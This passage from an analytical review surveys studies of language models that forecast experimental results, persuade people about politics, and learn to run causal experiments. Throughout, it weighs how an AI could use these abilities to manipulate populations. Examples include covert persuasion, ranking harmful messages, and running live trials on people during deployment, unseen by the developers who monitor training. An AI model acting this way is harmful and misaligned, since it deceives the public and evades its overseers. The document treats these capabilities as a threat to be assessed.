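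Researchers compare effects measured on different scales by dividing each effect by the standard deviation of its outcome, a measure of how much people differ. If exam marks have a standard deviation of 15 points, a course that raises the average mark by 3 points has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no outcome with an even split, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is 10 percentage points.

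Shao and colleagues counted the comparisons in which the data established that a prediction was within 0.2 standard deviations of the true effect. GPT-4's raw predictions passed this test in 58 of the 156 comparisons. A prediction of zero passed in 72, because many of the real effects were small. But GPT-4 also passed in 16 comparisons where zero failed, and a model that ignored the treatments would have done so in fewer than two. So GPT-4's predictions contained some information about which treatments have large effects.

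Ashokkumar and colleagues also tried GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are studies that test many treatments on the same outcome. The correlations were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. One likely reason for the lower correlations is that the treatments in a megastudy often resemble each other, which makes them hard to rank.

Forecasts like these can be misused even if they only rank existing options. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone choose the most harmful ones from a list.

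### Forecasting trials from their plans

Newer models can forecast an effect without simulating anyone. Many economists publicly register a description of a trial before they know its results. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) compares the forecasts six language models made from these descriptions with results that came out later. The trials covered subjects including AI tutoring, property tax appeals and HIV medication in Mozambique.

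One language model wrote forecasting questions from the registered plans, and another reviewed the questions. Neither model saw the finished papers. For example, one question was by how many percentage points a set of pricing offers would change the probability that a shop visitor bought something. The plans yielded 14,103 questions, but most had no clearly matching result in the paper or no result that Vivalt could convert to standard deviations. After further checks, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained.

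Vivalt scored each model only on papers whose results first appeared after the model's knowledge cut-off. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, has a cut-off of 30 April 2026, so its score is based on 862 questions from 21 papers released since May. The table compares its errors, in standard deviations, with those of two simple forecasts for the same questions. Squaring the errors gives more weight to large ones.

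| Forecast | Median error | Average error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
| No effect | – | – | 0.040 |

For a yes-or-no outcome with an even split, the median error of 0.053 is about 2.7 percentage points.

Some of Astra's measured error came from chance variation in the trial results. On the 538 questions for which Vivalt could estimate this sampling error, subtracting it lowers Astra's mean squared error from 0.024 to 0.015. In these units, a simple trial that splits N people into two equal groups has an expected squared error of 4/N, so Astra's forecasts were about as accurate as trials with 280 people each. Predicting the average of the other papers was about as accurate as a trial with 120 people, and predicting no effect was about as accurate as a trial with 100.

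More capable models tended to forecast better, but progress was uneven. On the same 21 papers, GPT-5.1 had a mean squared error of 0.030, and the four models between it and Astra all scored about 0.023. The differences among the newer models are small enough to be due to chance.

A harder standard is the average result of earlier trials of the same treatment and outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment. In an older collection of studies covering 47 such combinations, predicting each study from the others gave a median error of 0.093 and a mean squared error of 0.095. But the effects in that collection were larger than those in the 21 papers. When Vivalt scaled them down to match, the mean squared error fell to 0.035, and Astra's lead was no longer statistically significant. Astra may well predict better than an average of similar trials, but this comparison is not enough to establish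 that.

Vivalt also checked the models' calibration, meaning whether their forecasts were right on average and whether their stated certainty matched their accuracy. When Astra's forecast for one effect was 0.10 standard deviations higher than for another, the real effect was 0.086 higher on average, so GPT-4's tendency to exaggerate had nearly disappeared. The models also gave a range for each result that was supposed to contain it 80% of the time. GPT-5.1's ranges did so only 65% of the time, but the other five models' ranges did so between 75% and 83% of the time. Errors were generally larger when the range was wider, so the width of the range gave some indication of which effects a model would predict poorly. An AI could use that width to decide which of its plans most needed a live trial.

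### Checking for leaked results

These scores would mean little if the models' training data had included the results. A cut-off date is not enough to prevent this, because researchers often present findings before they publish a paper. Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures in seminar abstracts, slides, companion papers and news reports, and dropped a paper if any of its results might have been public. The models had no internet access and were told to report any results they recalled. They reported none for the papers Vivalt kept, but some for papers Vivalt had already excluded.

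Vivalt also removed the papers that each model had forecast best, since any leaked results would probably be among them. With about half the papers removed, every model still did better than the average of the remaining ones.

Some plans contained findings from a pilot study, from which Astra could have learned the answer in advance. The plan for a study of discrimination by nursing homes, for example, reported racial differences of 11 to 20 percentage points from a pilot. Leaving out papers with pilot findings reduces Astra's sample from 862 questions to 251. Astra's mean squared error on those 251 was 0.023, compared with 0.044 for predicting no effect, so its advantage did not depend on pilot findings.

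The selection of questions is a more serious limitation. Only about a tenth of the original questions remained, and Vivalt favoured trials with detailed plans, which may be the easiest to forecast. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when plans were longer. Someone planning a political campaign could write an equally long description of it, but might know much less about how the campaign would be carried out.

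### Realistic answers and correct effects

Ashokkumar and Vivalt could compare predicted effects with those measured in real trials. When there is no trial, developers often check whether simulated people give realistic answers. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) argue that this check is of little use.

Suppose 60% of people recycle without a message and 62% do so after reading one. A simulation that predicts 61% for both groups is off by only one point for each, but it wrongly predicts that the message has no effect. Another simulation that predicts 40% and 42% is 20 points too low for both groups, but it gets the two-point effect exactly right.

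Li and Ji had three language models play the participants in an experiment that tested 11 climate messages on 59,508 people in 62 countries. The models predicted the participants' beliefs about climate change, their support for climate policies and how much they did for the environment. On a 100-point scale, the predictions differed from each person's actual answers by 24 to 26 points on average. Two ordinary regressions did about as well, with errors of 23 and 24 points. But the language models' errors in predicting the messages' effects averaged about 9 points, twice as large as the regressions' errors.

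Choosing the most realistic simulation could make the predicted treatment effects less accurate. Li and Ji selected the prompt that gave the most accurate answers for people who had received no message, as a developer without experimental results might do. This prompt, which included answers from similar people, increased the error in the treatment effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error for environmental action rose from 8 points to 44. A prompt that asked the models to reason from a psychological theory reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations, but a developer testing for realism would not reliably have chosen it.

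Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10. Two further experiments with 20,785 people also showed no consistent relationship.

The three models were small and outdated by 2026, so the size of their errors is a poor guide to what newer models can do, but the logical point holds for any model. It weakens the case for simulators such as PolicySim, whose main evidence was that its simulated users often took the same actions as real ones. Vivalt's results are unaffected because they compare predicted effects with measured ones.

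The models had particular trouble predicting behaviour. Among real participants, belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with environmental action (0.11). In one model's answers, the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.75, depending on the prompt. These answers seem to overstate how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. A campaign that relied on them might persuade many people but get fewer of them to act than it expected.

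Field trials are a stricter test because they measure what people do. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) simulated two trials of efforts to increase COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. Official records showed who had been vaccinated. In the part of the Swedish trial the researchers held out for testing, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points.

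The researchers further trained four open models on 87,680 records from eight other vaccination experiments and six surveys. The models then predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and minus 5 points for the Swedish payment. Training the models instead on a fifth of the trial's own participants brought their predicted vaccination rates close to the real ones, but their predicted effects reproduced the chance errors in that small sample. The payment appeared to raise vaccination by only 1.6 points in the sample, and the models predicted 1.6 to 2.8. Across all five Swedish treatments, their typical error was between 2.3 and 3.0 points, compared with 2.3 points for assuming that no treatment had any effect.

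In Batistoni and colleagues' study, the models gave realistic answers but showed no useful knowledge of effects, although the trials were too noisy to rule out that the models had learned a little. The study used older models than Vivalt did, and asked them about individual participants instead of the effect itself. The result is therefore more a reason to doubt simulated participants than to doubt forecasts by the best models.

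### Experiments on groups

Strategy often depends on how committees and governments decide, so predictions about individuals may not be enough. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated a set of foreign-policy experiments from 2022. The experiments tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses, whether a higher death toll makes a military incident seem more deliberate, and whether people think less of a proposal when it comes from an adversary. Participants decided alone, in groups of equals, or in groups where a leader decided after hearing advice.

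The simulation used one copy of GPT-4o for each participant in a group. The copies discussed the problem in a shared chat and then privately recorded their decisions. Three experiments with two kinds of group gave six effects to compare. Five of the simulated effects had the same direction as the human ones, and four of those also matched in statistical significance.

Coin flips would match at least five of the six directions about 11% of the time. The original experiments were also public before GPT-4o came out, and the tendency to take risks to avoid losses is one of the best-known findings in psychology, so GPT-4o may have recognised the experiments or the biases they tested. This makes the study much weaker evidence about new situations than Vivalt's forecasts are.

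GPT-4o could not predict which people would respond most to a treatment. Zhu and colleagues checked 108 combinations of treatments and personal traits for individuals deciding alone. The trait changed the treatment's effect in six combinations for people and in eleven different ones for the simulation. Adding simulated answers to real ones also barely improved accuracy. With a quarter of the human data for individuals, it reduced the average error in the treatment effects from 0.086 to 0.085.

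Shao and colleagues had less success simulating group discussions in which each of five members knew different facts. In the human experiment, an AI facilitator led groups to bring up 2.9 more of the 30 facts. In simulated groups, the facilitator added 1.0 facts with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 1.4 with a Qwen model, but reduced the number by 1.8 with a Mistral model. Sonnet's groups brought up 27 facts without a facilitator, which left little room for improvement. People are often worse at sharing information than copies of a cooperative chatbot, and a strategist who wants to exploit a divided committee would need to know the size of that difference.

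### Borrowed experiments

These successes do not contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because a model trained on reports of experiments learns from interventions that other people carried out.

Vivalt's checks suggest that most of the forecasts did not come from remembering the results of the trials being forecast. Knowing how large effects usually are would also explain only a small part of Astra's accuracy. In Vivalt's sample, predicting the average effect in the other papers reduced the mean squared error by 13% compared with predicting no effect, while Astra reduced it by 47%. Most of Astra's advantage must therefore have come from connecting the details of each plan with what it knew about people and similar treatments.

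Training on reports of an experiment doesn't always enable a model to reproduce its results. OLMo 2, one of the open models that Batistoni and colleagues used, failed to reproduce the results of the Swedish vaccination trial, although its public training data include the trial. GPT-4o did better. It estimated the effect of the payment at 4.2 points, the same as the published estimate for the whole trial, but it was released after the trial and may have memorized the result.

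The further training on vaccination records also shows that a large experiment can provide few examples of treatment effects. A trial with 10,000 participants supplies 10,000 examples of how people behave, but only one example of a treatment effect if it has one treatment and one control group. The records contained just two cash payments whose effect on actual behaviour the researchers could observe. One had raised vaccination by a point, and a labelling error made the other look harmful. A model can't learn much about payments from those two results. To predict the effects of new treatments, it needs results from many different experiments, not just a few very large ones.

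It is unclear how much of a model's forecasting skill comes from reports of formal experiments and how much from ordinary stories, advice and arguments. One could find out by training a model on text without reports of experiments and measuring how much worse it forecasts. If it did nearly as well, that would be more worrying than a large drop, because people have written stories about blackmail, betrayal and revolution but have seldom run trials of them.

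### How far borrowed knowledge reaches

Researchers can score a forecast only if somebody runs the trial, so the tests leave out every action that nobody can randomise, including most of what a government or a conspirator might do. Researchers also choose treatments that they expect to be helpful or informative, and that an ethics committee will accept. Many participants agreed to take part, although some trials, such as one on how employers value a type of degree and one on discrimination by nursing homes, involved people who did not know they were being studied. Accurate forecasts of what such treatments do are only weak evidence that a model can forecast the effects of threats or deception.

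The forecasts are also too rough for some political purposes. The phone calls in Iowa and Michigan raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points, far less than Astra's median error of 2.7 points for an evenly split outcome. If a forecast is as informative as a trial with 280 people, it barely reduces the 40,000 people needed to measure an effect of one point. Astra would probably predict the effects of phone calls much more accurately than it predicts effects on average, but only because political scientists have already published many trials of such calls.

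Forecasts are more useful for narrowing down a long list. A campaign with a thousand possible messages could use a model to rank them, then test the top ten on real people. With the inaccurate simulator, four fifths of the best policy's apparent advantage was due to error. Astra's forecasts exaggerated differences between treatments much less, so someone who picked the most promising trial in Vivalt's sample would have lost only about a seventh of the expected advantage. But economists wrote the plans for those trials without trying to get a high forecast from a language model. A search through millions of invented plans would find some that the model overrates for reasons that were absent from the sample.

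A strategy also requires several correct predictions in a row. A model that picks the better of two options 80% of the time will get all five choices in a five-choice plan right only 33% of the time, if its errors are independent. None of the forecasting studies tested a sequence in which each action changes the situation for the next one.

The studies also did not test forecasts against people who resist. A tutoring programme has no opponent who gains if pupils fail to learn, and the adversary in the foreign-policy experiments was hypothetical. In a real contest, a rival can read the same published trials and use the same model to predict what the other side is likely to try.

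## Political persuasion by chatbots: what live feedback adds

A model that forecasts experiments relies on trials other people have run. An AI that acts on people can also learn from their reactions. Chatbots that argue about politics offer a way to measure how much this adds, since researchers have compared the same models with and without data on how much earlier conversations changed people's opinions.

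### The experiment

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot instructed to argue for the statement, and then rated it again. The 707 statements covered subjects such as health care, housing and immigration, and were balanced between left-wing and right-wing positions. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation, so an effect of 10 points means the conversations raised average agreement by 10 points out of 100.

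They then trained another model to predict how persuasive a reply would be, using 56,283 conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o for which they had measured the change in opinion. In later tests with new people, they used this predictor to choose among several replies drafted by a chatbot. In the training conversations, as in other chatbot logs, the choice of replies was partly random, but people gave ratings only before and after a conversation, so the predictor had to infer which replies had affected their opinions.

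The table compares the gain from this feedback with the gains from other changes. The open models are a small and a large version of Meta's Llama, and the commercial models come from OpenAI and xAI.

| Change | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with feedback, open models | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies with feedback, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 |
| Training open models to copy persuasive conversations | – | 0.26 |
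| Ten times as much computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.59 |
| The best instructions instead of basic ones | 8.3 | 2.29 |
| Personal information about the listener | 8.5 | 0.43 |

The personal information included the listener's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in some tests also traits such as age and party.

### Skill before feedback

Most of the models' persuasive effect came from skill they already had. Feedback accounted for about a quarter of the open models' final effect and 6% of the commercial models'.

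It is less clear that all of the existing skill came from text. The evidence is clearer for the open models, which the researchers had trained for conversation on 100,000 general dialogues not meant to teach persuasion. Commercial developers don't publish their later training, which may include learning from users' ratings of replies. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, more than the feedback on opinions added. Some of the commercial models' 9.8 points may therefore also come from people's reactions, though not from measured changes in opinion.

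Newer models have also been highly persuasive without special training. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared four chatbots with a video from a human advocate, measuring support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. An earlier study had found no significant difference in persuasiveness between an older model and human campaign material.

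Feedback helped weak models most. The preprint of the 2025 study *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that the small Llama model's effect was about 6 points without feedback and 9 with it, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Among open models with the same conversational training, ten times as much computing power added 1.83 points. On that trend, feedback's average gain of 2.32 points matched the gain from nearly twenty times as much computing power. Someone with a cheap model and access to people's reactions could therefore make up for much of the advantage of larger models.

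Copying about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added almost nothing. One possible reason is that a conversation can succeed because the listener was easy to persuade, so a model copying it learns little about which replies work. The predictor could partly allow for this because it assessed each reply in light of what the listener had already written.

Hackenburg and colleagues think their method underestimates what feedback can do. It could choose only among replies that a model had already drafted under one set of instructions, and the commercial models' drafts may have been too similar to leave much choice. Training a model directly on changes in opinion might add more.

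Experienced people did not clearly gain from feedback either. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 43 elite competitive debaters spent eight hours practising with a chatbot and studying transcripts of their own conversations, which showed how far each conversation had moved the listener. Afterwards, their effect on new listeners was 1.0 point higher, with a margin of error from −0.5 to 2.5.

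The gain from better instructions also depended on a live trial, because the researchers found the best instructions by testing them on people. An AI could read that result instead of repeating the trial, but the result might not apply to a different model. Chen, Kalla and Le found that the same instructions made no clear difference on average across four models and reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17 percentage points to 13.

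### What happened to accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also used a language model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims the chatbots made. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the changes that made chatbots more persuasive often made them less accurate. Using feedback to choose replies lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in the open models. The most persuasive instructions lowered it from 78% to 62% in the newer version of GPT-4o.

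The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, training, instructions and personal information moved opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

False claims were probably a side effect rather than the cause of the gains. When the researchers told the large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The predictor had learned only what changed opinions, so it did not reject replies for being false.

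### A secret trial on Reddit

A small live trial on people who have not agreed to it can take very little effort. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-generated comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The original poster can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, so the forum's users supplied the results. The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments.

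Neither the forum's 3.8 million users nor its moderators knew about the experiment. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the invented identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers did read the comments before posting them, as Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*.

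Reddit's spam filters eventually hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts, 404 Media reported, but the experiment came to light in April 2025 because the researchers told the moderators, who then told the users (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and threatened legal action. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning. The university also promised to investigate and to review how it assesses such research.

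The researchers decided not to publish, so outsiders cannot properly check the reported finding that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as comments written by people. But the episode weakens the idea that an AI would have to practise in public view. A small team collected reactions from real people for four months, and might have continued if it had not disclosed the experiment.

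However, it collected far fewer results than the survey experiment. At the same rate, collecting 56,283 results would take more than ten years. Collecting that many in four months would take about a thousand accounts, which would be much harder to hide.

The moderators disputed that a live test had been necessary. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) quotes them as saying that OpenAI had studied persuasion with data from the same forum "without experimenting on non-consenting human subjects." An archive can show which past comments earned deltas, but not how people react to a new one.

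### Whether the changes last

A campaign needs a change of opinion to last until people act on it. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted 2,782 people again five to ten months after they had talked with a chatbot or a person. By then, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Some effects fade faster. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) measured how warmly people felt towards the opposing party after a five-minute conversation with a chatbot, and only about 21% of the effect was left a week later. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a shift in moral judgements lasted at least two weeks, but with only about 50 participants, the experiment is weak evidence against the general pattern of decay.

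The one-month follow-up in the 2025 study did not include chatbots that used the feedback, so it is unclear how much of their extra effect would have lasted. The predictor had learned from ratings given immediately after a conversation, and may have favoured replies that impressed people only briefly. An AI aiming for lasting changes would have to wait for later feedback or assume that immediate reactions predict later ones.

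### From opinions to votes

Chatbots can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults talked with chatbots about real petitions, which they could then sign with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. They also increased donations to the organisations behind the petitions.

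However, the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first study and 0.18 in the second, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Feedback on opinions might therefore make a chatbot better at changing them without making it better at getting people to act. To get better at prompting action, an AI would need feedback on actions. Such feedback is easy to collect for petitions but not for votes, because elections are rare and ballots are secret.

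The evidence on votes is more limited. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, much less than the typical effect on policy opinions in the Hackenburg study. About a third of the change remained after a month.

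Lin and colleagues asked people about their voting intentions. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some Californians a chatbot with official information, then asked the whole sample whether and how they had voted in the 2024 referendums. The chatbot helped people answer detailed questions but had no clear effect on their reported turnout or votes. It was not built to persuade, so the study does not test what a campaign's chatbot would do. Neither study used official records to measure turnout, unlike the phone experiment in Iowa and Michigan.

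### Persuasion outside a paid survey

Most of these experiments paid people to have a single political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in a survey.

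The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical ballot on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert version would make a difference of 1 percentage point, which was not distinguishable from zero, and the open one would make a difference of 21 points.

The researchers had expected almost every user in the covert group to encounter the subject, but only a third had after five weeks. 40% never did, even after the researchers added features that encouraged conversations about economics. Lack of exposure was not the whole explanation, since the estimated effect on people who did encounter the arguments was only 0.068 standard deviations. Users in this group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

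Velez and colleagues used restrained instructions and studied only one issue, so a more determined campaign might be more persuasive, though it would also be easier to notice. According to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people both that a chatbot was an AI and that it was trying to persuade them reduced its effect by 6.8 points.

The difference between the survey and everyday use was about tenfold, similar to the Stanford simulator's error for voting reminders. Feedback from real people in an artificial setting can thus mislead a planner much as a simulator can. An AI would have to test covert persuasion in ordinary use to learn how well it works there, and in that setting opportunities to persuade are scarce and feedback accumulates slowly.

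None of these experiments included an opposing campaign that answered the chatbot's arguments. If two rivals reached the same voters with equally capable chatbots, their existing skills might largely cancel out, and a small advantage from feedback could determine which side gained. But the predictor in the 2025 study had learned from conversations with only one persuader, so it might choose worse replies for people who had just heard the other side.

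## Learning how to experiment from passive data

In the persuasion studies, researchers decided what to test and the chatbots benefited from the results. An AI acting alone would have to choose its own tests, and might learn how from records of other people's experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents only to imitate recorded experimenters. The agents then ran their own experiments and found causal links absent from the training data.

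### Experiment first, then pursue the goal

Suppose an expert meets a series of unfamiliar systems. In each one, the expert sets each variable in turn, watches how the others respond, and then uses the results to pursue a goal. An imitator has to learn this fixed routine of interventions and how to choose a good action from the results. The routine works just as well on a system that nobody has recorded. After carrying it out, the imitator has the same information as the expert would have, so it could in principle choose equally well.

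The causal hierarchy theorem does not rule this out, because the imitator learns only the experimental method from the records. It learns the new system's causal structure from its own interventions. If the campaigns it imitated chose which households to visit by coin toss, it would do the same in Northfield and find that visits there have no effect.

The argument works only if the expert starts out as ignorant as the imitator. An expert who already knew the answer would act on it at once, and the imitator would learn to act just as confidently without knowing the answer. Lampinen and colleagues quote a warning by Pedro Ortega and others that expert demonstrations alone are in general not enough to train such an imitator. Political records often have this problem, because ministers and campaign managers act on private knowledge and seldom start with neutral tests.

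### Tests on unfamiliar systems

In the main experiment, every episode had a new system of five variables, A to E, with randomly drawn links between them. The agent had five steps to explore. At each step it set one variable to 4 or −4 and saw the values of all five. It was then told which variable to raise as high as possible.

In the training data, D never influenced E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated. In the tests, D was the strongest influence on E, and the agent had to raise E. An agent that had only memorised which variables affect which would have ignored D. The actual agent earned close to the highest possible reward.

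Simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of E or relying on correlations, can also do fairly well at this task. Lampinen and colleagues compared the agent's choices with those of four such rules and the expert, and the expert's were clearly the closest match. They also trained agents that could only watch the system during the exploration phase, or that skipped the phase. Both did much worse, so the agent still needed live interventions when it met a new system.

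The variety of the training data strongly affected how well the agent handled new patterns of links. The original data contained 1,277 different patterns. With 428, the agent did less well, and with 195 it did poorly.

In a harder version with ten variables, the agent received a cue showing which five were relevant. It learned to test each relevant variable once and ignore the rest, even for combinations it had never seen. But nobody gives a political strategist such a cue. The designers also gave the agent a separate input and action for each variable, and the systems had no feedback loops, which are common in politics. An earlier study by Kosoy and others, cited by Lampinen and colleagues, found that imitation worked poorly on a different causal task.

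### Explanations

Lampinen and colleagues also used a game in which objects differ in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the agent earns a reward for picking up the object that is unique in one of these features, but it isn't told which feature. It first gets three trials in which it can alter an object and see whether its choice earns a reward. In the final trial, it can't alter anything, and each object is unique in a different feature.

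During training, the agent also had to predict short explanations, for example that an object was correct because its shape was unique. It learned much less readily without these explanations. In another test, the rewarded objects in the training data were unique in all three features, so agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture.

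Explanations can therefore supply causal knowledge that the data lack. They can presumably mislead an agent just as easily, since these agents followed whichever explanation they received. This would be a problem with memoirs and official statements, whose writers often have reasons to misrepresent why something worked.

The researchers then turned the game into text for Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond predicting text. They gave it four worked examples in which only two of the three features mattered, then tested it on a game in which the third mattered. Chinchilla could discover and use the third feature only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

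This ability was fragile. When the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer, Chinchilla did far worse with texture, the feature the expert always tried last. None of those examples showed two failed experiments in a row, so Chinchilla had no example of what to do after a second failure.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the experiments and explanations in ordinary training text may sometimes be enough for a language model to propose its own experiments and interpret the results, at least with a suitable prompt.

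### Newer tests of language models as experimenters

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave people and six language models a machine and four objects, two of which could affect it. Under one rule, either of the two would switch the machine on, and under the other, both had to be present. Participants could test any combination of objects before naming the two that could affect the machine and the rule. The table shows how many got everything right.

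| | Either object is enough | Both are needed | Average tests when both were needed (successful attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 | 10.9 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 12.0 |

GPT-5 did better than the average person, although the best people needed only 8.5 tests under the harder rule. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) used a similar machine, and every agent solved every run in which one object was enough.

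Samiei and colleagues also had some people watch another participant's tests without choosing any themselves. Under the harder rule, 45% of them identified the right objects, compared with 69% of those who had chosen the tests, though both groups had seen the same results. People, at least, seem to learn less from reading about an experiment than from running it.

Larger systems are harder. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) lets models observe a system, run a limited number of interventions and then report its causal links. The score combines the share of true links that a model finds with the share of its reported links that are true. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, while random guessing scored 23.6%. A classical statistical method with a simple rule for choosing interventions scored 42.7%. Deb and colleagues present these figures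 to check the benchmark, not to judge the models. An AI could run the classical method itself, but giving the models statistical tools often led them to decline to answer rather than experiment better.

Two other papers describe more general weaknesses. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) finds that language models explore unfamiliar environments poorly but get better results when trained to explore. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) cites evidence that research agents have trouble checking intermediate results and abandoning approaches that don't work. Stronger models have appeared since most of these tests, so the scores probably understate what the best models can now do.

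### When more experimental data does not help

*Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) tested whether a model's causal reasoning improves as records of experiments make up a larger share of its training data, using small models trained from scratch on artificial worlds. In the test worlds, raising X raised Y, but a hidden confounder made the two negatively correlated.

Xun varied the share of training examples that came from interventions and asked each model how Y would respond to a change in X. Each question came with four observational records.

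| Share of interventional examples | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct direction | 50% | 30% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Xun attributes the 50% in the first column to blind guessing. With more interventional training, the models predicted larger effects but still copied the direction of those effects from the observational records given alongside the question.

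Changing those records made much more difference. Xun trained three models entirely on interventional questions but gave each different evidence with the questions. With only observational records, the model got the direction right in 7 of 50 worlds and reversed it in 29. With half observational records and half results of interventions on X, it was right in 18 and reversed it in 19. With only the results of interventions, it was right in 41 and reversed it in 4.

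These models were tiny and could not choose their own experiments, so the study is weak evidence about how well a leading model would reason. But it suggests that an AI with a large archive and a few new trial results might let the archive override the trials, even when the trials are better evidence.

### How few trials could be enough

Despite these weaknesses, an AI could plausibly enter a society whose causal structure it doesn't know but has learned how to discover. It would then need to run live trials during deployment instead of training. Developers monitoring training would see no experiments on people, and the AI might need few of them later.

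Emadi gives a lower limit on how few. Suppose N causal models fit the records and each trial has at most R possible results. A series of t trials can then produce at most R^t different sequences of results. If that is less than N, at least two models must share a sequence, and the trials can't tell them apart. A guaranteed answer therefore requires

R^t ≥ N

With 1,000 models and two possible results per trial, nine trials are too few, because 2⁹ is 512. Ten may be enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The minimum number of trials grows slowly with the number of models. A million models require at least 20 trials, and a billion require at least 30.

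Suppose one of 1,000 officials leaks every document to a newspaper. An investigator can give each half of the officials a slightly different version of a document, see which version the newspaper prints, and repeat this with the half that contains the leaker. Ten documents are enough. If every official gets a different version, R is 1,000 and one document is enough. But an investigator who can test only one official at a time may need 999 trials, even though the formula still gives ten. The limit is achievable only if the available trials divide the possibilities efficiently.

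In the denser of Emadi's committee examples, which has two layers of ten people, the voting records are consistent with 2^100 possible patterns of influence. Forcing each member of the first layer to vote no, one at a time, reveals the whole pattern in ten trials. Each trial shows which of the ten people in the second layer follow that member, so it has up to 2^10 possible results.

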